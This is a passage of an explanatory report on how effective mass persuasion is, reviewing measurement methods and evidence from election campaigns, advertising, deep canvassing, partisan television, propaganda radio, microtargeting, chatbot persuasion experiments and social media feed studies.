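# How effective is mass persuasion? Evidence from campaigns, AI persuaders and AI companions

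## What persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Mass persuasion is an organised attempt to use communication to change what large numbers of people believe, prefer or do. Political parties, advertisers, charities, governments and news outlets have long practised it, and conversational AI systems can now attempt it too. This report covers how well persuasion works on people and whether conversational AI opens channels of influence that did not already exist in the attention economy, where media and platforms compete for people's time. It also covers whether individuals can resist a highly agreeable AI companion, meaning an AI system they use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Published effects range from under half a percentage point to more than twenty, and a good part of that range comes from differences in what researchers measured.

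### Persuasion, manipulation and mobilisation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. If a woman shows her neighbour a year of heating bills and he decides to insulate his loft as a result, she has persuaded him. *Persuasion*, a survey of the field evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), limits the term to the effects of messages, so paying or forcing people to act doesn't count.

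Mobilisation means getting people who already agree to act. A party volunteer who offers a known supporter a lift on polling day may well gain a vote without changing any opinion. Mobilisation and opinion change can occur in different people within the same experiment. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. When the chatbot backed the participant's own candidate, the stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.4 points out of 100 among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. When it backed the opponent, it had no significant effect on that likelihood. Candidate preferences shifted mostly among people whose chatbot argued against their initial choice.

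Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example through deception, guilt or dependence. A mother who sighs that she will just spend Christmas alone, to make her son cancel his trip, is manipulating him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. In the paper's scheme, deception is a special case of manipulation, coercion restricts a person's options, and nudging changes how the options are presented.

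The scheme is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the rival accounts and their counterexamples. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, since the target usually sees what is going on. If it is trickery, a guilt trip qualifies because it induces more guilt than the situation warrants, but peer pressure may not, because the threatened disapproval can be real. If it is pressure short of coercion, peer pressure qualifies but a con man's deception does not, since he need not pressure anyone. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers all these cases but does not explain what they have in common. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, since it would include graphic warnings about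 smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, also calls the distinction contentious in practice.

Measuring a change in someone's beliefs does not show whether evidence or guilt caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. They call the change "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, since honest arguments may have caused some of it. Most published effect sizes measure only the change, so they cannot be used to judge whether the influence was fair.

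### How researchers isolate an effect

People who watch a partisan channel often agreed with it before they started watching. Simply comparing them with people who don't watch would overstate the channel's effect by including opinions they already held. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning the message by chance, so that in a large enough sample the groups are alike on average in every other respect. The control group, which does not get the message, shows what would have happened without it, and the difference in outcomes between the groups is the message's effect.

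*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 5,198 online participants to watch a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state tuition at state colleges, to discuss that proposal with a chatbot, or to watch a video on an unrelated subject. The unrelated video was a placebo that took up participants' time without carrying the message.

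The measured effect depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards, so their estimates measure the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading, which is a harder test than a comparison with nothing. Lin and colleagues compared pro-Harris with pro-Trump conversations, so the difference between their groups combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris ended up 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. Within the pro-Harris group, it rose by 2.1 points between the start and the end of the session.

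Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before seeing any data, researchers file a public plan that names the outcomes they will examine and the analysis they will run. Without this plan, they could test ten outcomes in several subgroups and report whichever comparison came out large. Lin and colleagues preregistered their American analysis of voting likelihood, but they devised the vote-choice analysis afterwards and label it exploratory. The 3.1 and 2.1 points above therefore deserve somewhat less weight than the mobilisation figures.

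Randomised studies come in two main forms. In a survey experiment, recruited and usually paid participants receive a message and answer a questionnaire. Researchers control exactly who sees what, but the setting is artificial. Chen's participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to a press notice from Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real political environments. A field experiment takes place in ordinary life. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a long series in which researchers picked households at random for a get-out-the-vote visit, call or letter, then checked turnout in public records rather than asking people whether they had voted. In Texas, a campaign for governor agreed to randomise which media markets would get its television advertising early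 and which late.

When researchers cannot randomise who is exposed to a message, they can use a natural experiment, which compares people whose exposure differed by accident. For example, some American towns had Fox News on their cable systems by 2000 and others did not, and the independent Russian station NTV reached only parts of the country before the 1999 parliamentary election. These comparisons are reliable only if the differences in exposure really were accidental. If cable companies had added Fox first in towns that were already moving towards the Republicans, researchers would mistake that shift for an effect of the channel. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who studied the Fox case, argued that its spread was largely accidental once they had adjusted for the characteristics of the towns. The design does not guarantee this, so readers have to judge the claim for themselves.

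### The persuasion rate

Raw results from these studies are not comparable as they stand. The arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 percentage points, access to NTV moved votes by 2.2 points, and a free subscription to the *Washington Post* raised the self-reported Democratic vote by 11.2. To put such figures on one footing, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan had introduced in 2007. It estimates the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom the message changes:

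f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of the treatment group that does what the persuader wants, such as voting for a given party, and yC is the same share in the control group. The terms eT and eC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that the message reached. The term y0 is the share who would do what the persuader wants without any message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to convince. Researchers can seldom observe y0, so they usually use yC instead.

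Suppose a candidate has 52 per cent support in towns that carry a friendly channel and 50 per cent in towns that do not, and the channel's audience is 40 percentage points larger in the towns that carry it. Dividing the 2-point gap in support by the 40-point gap in exposure gives 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, so the channel won over 5 per cent of the additional people it reached. If half of all voters would have backed her anyway, only the other half could be converted, so the persuasion rate is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

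The same calculation gives 11.6 per cent for Fox News, 10.2 for NTV and 20 for the *Washington Post*. The raw effects differ by a factor of 28, but these rates differ only by a factor of two, because the channels varied far more in how many extra people they reached than in how much they affected those people.

A high persuasion rate does not necessarily mean a large effect on the outcome. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only 10 per cent of the treatment group receive one and 80 per cent of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50 per cent. Because the formula applies to any yes-or-no behaviour, including turnout, a "persuasion rate" may describe pure mobilisation.

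Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, accept the reason for dividing by 1 − y0, which is to exclude people who already agreed, but object that the two parts of the formula can describe different people. The change in support divided by the change in exposure concerns those whom the channel newly reached, whereas 1 − y0 concerns everybody. Suppose a channel reaches an extra 10 per cent of a town and support rises from 60 to 65 per cent. Half of the newly reached have changed their minds, and dividing 0.5 by the 0.4 of the town that was unconvinced gives an impossible 125 per cent, because the newly reached included a larger share of unconvinced people than the whole town did. The published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate. The rate can also be understated. When nobody knows how many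 people read a leaflet or catalogue, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group did, which gives a lower bound. Persuasion rates are best read as a rough common scale that can distinguish 1 per cent from 10 per cent, but probably not 10 from 13.

### Points on a scale and shares of the vote

Survey experiments mostly record agreement on a scale, often from 0 to 100, before and after the message. A 5-point shift on such a scale can change the vote by much more or less than 5 percentage points. If a hundred voters each support a proposal only when their agreement is above 50, and a message raises everyone's agreement by 5 points, only those who started between 45 and 50 switch from no to yes. That could be nobody if opinion is polarised, or all hundred if everyone began at 48. The average shift would also be 5 points if five people went from 0 to 100 and the other ninety-five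 did not move.

In actual data, the shift on a scale can be larger or smaller than the shift in percentage points. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, while stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, with no significant difference between the two camps. In the tuition experiment, the percentage-point shift was larger. Chen and colleagues averaged three policy questions with answers from 1 to 5, and the chatbot raised that average by 0.363, equivalent to about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The share who supported the tuition proposal itself rose by about 13 percentage points, though the comparison is inexact because the average includes two other questions. The unit also affects the measured speed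 of decay, the loss of a persuasive effect over time. Five weeks later, the scale effect was 0.206, or 57 per cent of its first value, but the percentage-point effect had dropped to about 5, under 40 per cent of its first value.

People don't always act on their stated intentions, so Akbulut and colleagues followed their 0–100 belief question with tasks that asked participants first to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money. At the other extreme, some evaluations only ask people how persuasive they find a message. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing its 2024 assessment of the o1 model primarily on such ratings, which rarely correlate with the attitude change measured in experiments.

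### From one conversation to a population

The influence of a campaign on a whole population is a product of four terms:

people reached × share who engage × effect per engagement × share that lasts

Chen and colleagues use a shorter version, taken from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Their figures can also be used to work through the longer version. Suppose an advertisement for a political chatbot reaches a million people and 1 per cent of them start talking to it. The team achieved close to that rate on Meta, Facebook's parent company, by offering a dollar per chat. With the 13-point effect from the survey experiment, those 10,000 conversations would produce 1,300 additional supporters. About 500 would remain a month later, or one in every 2,000 people who saw the advertisement.

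Because the terms multiply, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would have the same effect as doubling the share of people willing to talk to it. But engagement has much more room to grow, since 1 per cent could in principle rise a hundredfold, whereas an effect of 13 points could not grow even eightfold. The potential effect of a chatbot that people already consult every day is therefore a different question from that of one a campaign has to advertise.

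No common type of study measures all four terms separately. Survey experiments secure reach and engagement by paying participants, so they measure the effect per engagement. They can also measure the share that lasts if participants answer a follow-up questionnaire (3,412 of Chen's 5,198 did). The effect per engagement corresponds to the persuasion rate multiplied by the share not yet convinced. In the worked example above, that is 10 per cent of one half, or 5 points for each person reached. Field experiments measure the combined result for everyone a campaign tried to contact, after any decay by election day. Researchers can separate engagement from effect only if someone records who opened the door. Natural experiments also give a combined figure, sometimes after years of exposure, and take their exposure rates from audience surveys. Platform and advertiser logs record reach and engagement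 but not whether people changed their minds.

The effect per engagement may be smaller in practice than in the study that measured it, which is a problem for estimates that multiply figures from different studies, as the chatbot example does. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey-experiment effect would remain for a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. The estimate of 500 lasting supporters doesn't allow for any such reduction and is probably too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives reasons to expect AI persuaders to have smaller effects outside the laboratory, where people have more to lose by being wrong and hear from rival persuaders, who are absent from an experiment with a single chatbot.

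## Field evidence on campaigns, advertising and propaganda

Much of the best field evidence on persuasion comes from American elections, where campaigns contact voters one at a time and can leave some out at random. Elections are also a hard place to change anyone's mind, because most voters know each candidate's party and hear from both sides for months.

### Campaign contact

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports on 49 field studies, 40 existing and nine new. The existing studies covered mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and television and online advertising. Most were randomised, and a real campaign had chosen whom to approach and what to say. Kalla and Broockman pooled them in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The averages below are in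 percentage points of support for the campaign's side, and the intervals show the range of values compatible with the data.

| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
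| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Late in a general election, a campaign wins over about one voter for every 800 it contacts. Kalla and Broockman call this zero for practical purposes, and their most optimistic reading of the data is one in 175. At that rate, a campaign that reached a million people would gain about 5,700 votes, which could decide a very close race. The one-in-800 average is probably a little too high, if anything, because they also learned of at least five experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up.

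The older doorstep experiments were too imprecise to support firm conclusions, so Kalla and Broockman ran their nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation. In the randomised studies, voters first filled in a long online survey on many topics. Canvassers then visited them with either a political message or a placebo conversation that opened in the same way, so that the researchers could compare the people who came to the door in each group. Follow-up surveys measured voters' views of the candidates. In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of one point.

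The same organisation has canvassed effectively in other elections, so poor canvassing does not explain this result. It raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary, and turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina during the 2016 general election. Timing and party labels explain more. In late August 2016, Working America's visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 5.9 points. When the researchers surveyed the same voters again close to election day, the effect had disappeared, and visits made in the autumn had no immediate effect either. The randomised television campaign for Governor Rick Perry in Texas also raised his support at first, by 5.4 points, but the gain disappeared within a week.

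Kalla and Broockman argue that by the autumn voters have learned what they want to know about the candidates and otherwise rely on party labels. Primaries and ballot measures have no such labels, so by this argument campaigns should persuade more voters there. Their data support this more firmly for ballot measures than for primaries, where the pooled interval includes zero.

Early contact is one of their two exceptions to the rule of no effect, though its effect seldom lasts until election day. The other is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the opposing side spends heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then sent them letters saying that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. The letters moved the vote by 3.9 points. In North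 Carolina in 2016, leaflets about the governor's support for a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms won over Black voters but put off white ones. Working America learned this only from its own experiment, then dropped many white voters from its lists.

Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, puts the gain from such targeting at 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. These effects are large for a campaign, but some of the evidence comes from comparisons without random assignment, and the academic paper warns that the few positive results could be flukes. Most of the experiments also tested the effect of one extra contact, so they could have missed small effects that add up over a whole campaign.

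### Political advertisements

The meta-analysis included few studies of television, which takes the largest share of campaign money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed a sample of Americans either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then immediately asked about the candidates. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Participants had agreed to watch and answered within minutes, so the same advertisements probably affect ordinary television viewers even less.

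A small average could hide large effects on particular people. Coppock and colleagues looked for these and found similar results for attacks and promotions, for Democrats and Republicans, and in battleground states and elsewhere. Their evidence that advertisements all work about equally well is weaker than their evidence that the average effect is small. One of their four statistical tests found more variation than chance would produce, and the effect on voting intention had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, nearly three times its average. An *Errata* note on the paper also corrects another test's p-value from 0.96 to 0.0961, which is much closer to the usual threshold but still misses it. A campaign that tests its advertisements and airs only the best might therefore beat the average by a point or two.

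Television advertising seems to have much larger effects in lesser-known contests, such as those for state treasurer, than in presidential elections. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found this by comparing election results in places that had received more and less advertising. They did not randomly assign the advertising, and they concede, in a passage that The New Republic quotes, that there are "significant limitations" to what anyone knows about how television advertising affects election results.

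### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a longer kind of doorstep conversation, in which the canvasser asks for the voter's views, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), an early study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014, claimed that a short conversation could permanently change opinions on gay marriage. The journal retracted the paper within months, after the first author admitted falsifying details of the study. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had found the problems while trying to repeat the work.

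They then ran an experiment of their own in Miami, which they reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spoke to 501 voters at their doors, either about transgender people, for about ten minutes, or about recycling. The conversations about transgender people made voters' feelings towards them about 10 points warmer on a 0–100 scale, and acceptance remained higher three months later. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups until the third survey, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. The gap was then 0.36 on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack advertisement lowered support for the law in both groups but did not close the gap.

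*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reported three larger experiments, involving 6,869 voters, that found smaller effects. The Miami conversations had shifted attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), counting everyone who came to the door. In the new experiments, conversations in person shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, both on immigration and on transgender people, and conversations by phone shifted them by 0.04. In the immigration experiment, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that a voter strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 per cent. The effects were still present in the final surveys, about four and a half months later on average.

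The immigration experiment also tested a shorter conversation, in which canvassers made the same arguments and corrected the same misconceptions but exchanged no stories. This version had no detectable effect. The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one five, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the difference, because longer conversations did no better in the next experiment. In that experiment, a video of other people's stories worked as well as the video combined with stories from the voter and canvasser. A later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), favours "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

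Deep canvassing is hard to scale up. In the immigration experiment, canvassers spoke to only 2,374 of the 7,870 people on their lists, or about 30 per cent, and some of those ended the conversation early. But it can shift opinions durably even in the middle of an election campaign. The immigration conversations took place just before the 2018 midterms, when immigration was a prominent subject.

### Partisan television

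People spend far more time watching a television channel than talking to a canvasser. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated the small Republican gain from Fox News by comparing how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without the channel. They measured votes, years after some viewers had started watching, so the result cannot be a temporary change in survey answers.

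Broockman and Kalla later studied the same question by paying Fox viewers to watch CNN. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of 763 regular Fox viewers received $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020, while the other 459 carried on as before. CJR (2022) reports that 92 per cent of the viewers identified as Republican and all had rarely watched CNN. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and the researchers used quizzes to check that they were watching attentively.

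*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the published version, gives its result in the title and attributes part of a partisan channel's influence to "partisan coverage filtering", which means reporting selectively on the topics that favour one side (Fortune, 2022). Viewers who might doubt a claim on screen have no chance to doubt a story that the channel leaves out. The changes largely faded after the payments stopped and most of the viewers went back to Fox. According to PolitiFact, Broockman told an audience that partisan channels get some of their power from their viewers' reluctance to watch anything else.

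The experiment tested what happens when Fox viewers add a good deal of CNN to their week rather than switch completely. As Truth or Fiction notes, the researchers never told the paid group to stop watching Fox. Very few of these people would have watched CNN without the money, so the experiment measured how persuasive an opposing channel is once people watch it, but did not address the harder task of getting them to watch.

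### Radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda

Radio studies provide evidence from settings where one side controlled the medium. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared election results, Nazi party membership and antisemitic acts in places with better and worse radio reception, which depended on the location of transmitters and the terrain between them and the listener. Until 1933 the governments of the Weimar Republic used radio against the Nazis, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations. By the election that March, good reception helped his party instead.

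Once in power, the Nazis broadcast antisemitic propaganda to the whole country, but its effect depended on local history. In places with a long history of antisemitism, better radio reception led to more denunciations of Jews and other hostile acts. The propaganda backfired in places that had historically been more tolerant, so a national average would have hidden both effects.

The Rwandan station RTLM called for violence against the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that received the signal with nearby villages where hills blocked it. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each village. Better reception increased participation by militias and ordinary civilians. It also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted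 for a minority of the killing overall.

Prosecutions do not show whether the broadcasts made people hate their neighbours. RTLM may instead have told people who already hated them that the authorities approved and that others were joining in. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators, who more often described face-to-face pressure from other men and local leaders than anything they had heard on air. This fits with an effect that spread from village to village, and suggests that much of the radio's effect was to mobilise people.

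### Covert and targeted campaigns

Before the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Gregory Eady and colleagues, 2023) linked people's survey answers to the Twitter accounts they followed to work out who could have seen the Russian posts. Most of the exposure was among a very small group of users, mainly strong Republicans, whose views had the least room to shift. Posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

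The study makes a large direct effect of the Twitter accounts unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, because it covers only one platform and exposure wasn't random. It also doesn't cover the effect of the Democratic emails that Russia stole and released, which reached the public through ordinary news coverage.

Another worry is that persuaders could use personal data to find what each person is most susceptible to. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) ran Facebook advertisements that matched or mismatched the personality they had inferred from people's "likes". For example, a beauty product had a lively advertisement designed for extraverts and a quieter one for introverts, and people in each group saw one or the other. Matching advertisements drew considerably more clicks and purchases than mismatched ones.

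Dean Eckles and colleagues (2018) replied that the comparison was not a proper experiment. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then picks which members of that audience see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have already differed from those who saw the other one. This is a serious objection, because randomising is meant to prevent such differences. Even if the gains are real, they are relative. Few people who see an online advertisement buy the product, so a large relative gain can mean a handful of extra sales.

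Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, avoided the delivery problem by using survey experiments. They tested many political messages in advance and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. They then compared targeting with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the message that had done best on average. Targeting had a clear advantage, but mainly on one of the two issues they studied, and using more than one personal characteristic added no detectable benefit. A campaign could apparently get most of the benefit from knowing a voter's party or age. The study used ready-made messages, whereas an AI system can write a new one for each listener.

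These results make Cambridge Analytica's reputation look exaggerated. The British consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without proper consent and advertised itself as expert in psychological persuasion. After a long investigation, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted whether its results matched its sales pitch. She found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries. Her office investigated the handling of data and did not measure the effect on votes, so its findings undermine the company's claims but do not show that its campaigns had no effect.

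### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws on results like these to argue that people are vigilant rather than gullible. He reasons from evolution that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Communication survives because people check what they hear against what they already believe, weigh the reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this open vigilance, because the same checks let people accept surprising claims that come with good arguments or from a source they trust. He concludes that mass persuasion usually fails when it goes against its audience's beliefs, and that when it succeeds, it mostly does so by telling people what they were already inclined to think.

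The campaign experiments fit Mercier's theory well, and so does the failure of Nazi radio in tolerant districts. Other results fit it less well. Vigilance works on claims that people hear, so it offers little protection against a channel that leaves information out. The Fox viewers who watched CNN also learned from a source that most of them had good reason to distrust, although Mercier could reply that his theory allows for this openness to new information.

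Rwanda is a more serious difficulty for Mercier's theory. Mercier argues that many false beliefs are held lightly and have little effect on behaviour, but in Rwanda people took part in genocide. If RTLM mainly told willing people that it was time to act, the theory still holds, but it is less reassuring, because a broadcaster can then do enormous harm without fooling anyone.

The theory also risks circularity, because whenever propaganda works, a defender can say that the audience must have been sympathetic already. Researchers need a measure of sympathy from before the broadcasts to test this claim, which is why the German study is valuable. Prior sympathy was not necessary for deep canvassing in Miami, where the conversations worked on people who began less accepting than average as well as on those who began more accepting. Mercier's account is consistent with this result if the canvassers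 earned some trust by listening, but it did not predict that arguments alone would have no effect.

### Why the effects differ so much

Repetition accounts for part of the gap. The people paid to watch CNN saw about 25 hours of it in a month, the length of 3,000 thirty-second advertisements, while most participants in the advertising experiments saw one or two advertisements. The effects do not grow in proportion to viewing time, since no one's opinion can move 3,000 times as far as a single advertisement moves it. But regular viewing also renews an effect that would otherwise decay, as the viewers' return to Fox showed.

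Control of the available information matters as well. German radio could switch from hurting the Nazis to helping them within weeks because whichever government was in power decided what it broadcast. In an American general election, voters have already heard from both sides when a canvasser arrives. Kalla and Broockman found that the vast majority of voters in their competitive races had received no other persuasive visit, so earlier visits are unlikely to explain why canvassing had no effect. Their experiments cannot show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning, since both sides were active around every voter they studied.

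People seem easier to persuade about subjects they know less about. The largest campaign effects came from primaries and ballot measures, and from telling voters facts they had missed, such as the Oregon senator's record on abortion. Views on Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton barely changed even when researchers asked immediately after an advertisement, so fading over time cannot be the only reason presidential campaigns show such small effects. The tuition proposal in Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment had no candidate or party label attached, so on this evidence, opinions about it should have been much easier to change than a vote for president.

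People who already sympathize with a message have little room to change their opinions, which is one reason the Russian accounts achieved so little among committed Republicans. But sympathetic people are the easiest to move to action. Kalla and Broockman estimate that Working America's canvassers would probably have gained more votes in 2016 by getting supporters to the polls than by trying to convert opponents, even though a convert adds a vote for the candidate and takes one from the rival, while an extra supporter at the polls only adds one.

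Finally, the result can depend on when the survey is done. If the Ohio experiment had ended in early September 2016, it would have been recorded as a success, with an effect of nearly six points. The same caution applies to any experiment that measures opinion only once, on the same day as the persuasion, on a subject nobody else is campaigning about.

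## Experiments on social media feeds

Unlike canvassing or advertising, a social media feed could change people's minds without anyone intending it, because the software that orders the posts determines which arguments, insults and news stories they see. Researchers have tested this by altering users' feeds and paying people to leave a platform. Their results give a baseline for judging how much influence conversational AI adds.

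### How engagement ranking selects content

In a chronological feed, a user sees posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. A feed ranked for engagement can also draw on accounts she doesn't follow. The software uses past behaviour to estimate how likely she is to like, comment on or share each post, then combines the estimates into a score. A simple version would be:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share)

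Each P is a probability, and the company sets the weights. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10, and she is unlikely to share anything. A cousin's holiday photo, with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insult aimed at the other party, with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment, scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it appears first. The score does not measure whether a post is true or fair. The same problem arises when developers train chatbots on user approval.

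Engagement ranking may also create a feedback loop in which people react mostly to posts they agree with, the software shows them more of the same, and their views harden. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe this loop as a leading hypothesis with mixed evidence. They found that users of X, formerly Twitter, engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile, so engagement ranking may make feeds more hostile mainly by showing more political posts.

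*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that participants would see in X's ranked feed and in its chronological one. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, and those in the chronological feed had 2,781. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27 per cent more often. Conservative posts appeared 20 per cent more often and liberal posts 3 per cent more often. These figures don't show whether anyone at X intended to favour conservative posts. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

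### The 2020 election studies

Academics and Meta collaborated on the largest experiments, which took place during the 2020 American presidential election. They recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. Meta's researchers helped run the studies, but the lead academics took no payment and had the final say over the analysis and text.

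For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The chronological feeds showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Users' polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Another experiment removed reshared posts, which users pass on from other accounts. Reshares increased the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably affect their beliefs or opinions, according to the paper's title as listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

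*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that echo chambers cause polarisation. The study included 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages further down the feeds of a randomly chosen group of them. Like-minded sources supplied 36 per cent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54 per cent for the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 21 to 28 per cent, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

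None of the study's eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (3 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25) or more. That doesn't exclude an effect as large as the 0.08 that Kalla and Broockman found for in-person deep canvassing. But seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03, so an effect of 0.08 looks unlikely on most of the measures.

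Part of the explanation may be that politics made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. Users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained. David Lazer, who worked on the studies, told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms make it easier for people to do what they are already inclined to do.

Deactivation experiments test the effect of a whole platform. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Five extra weeks off either platform had no significant effect on hostility towards the other party, polarisation on issues or belief in the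 election's legitimacy.

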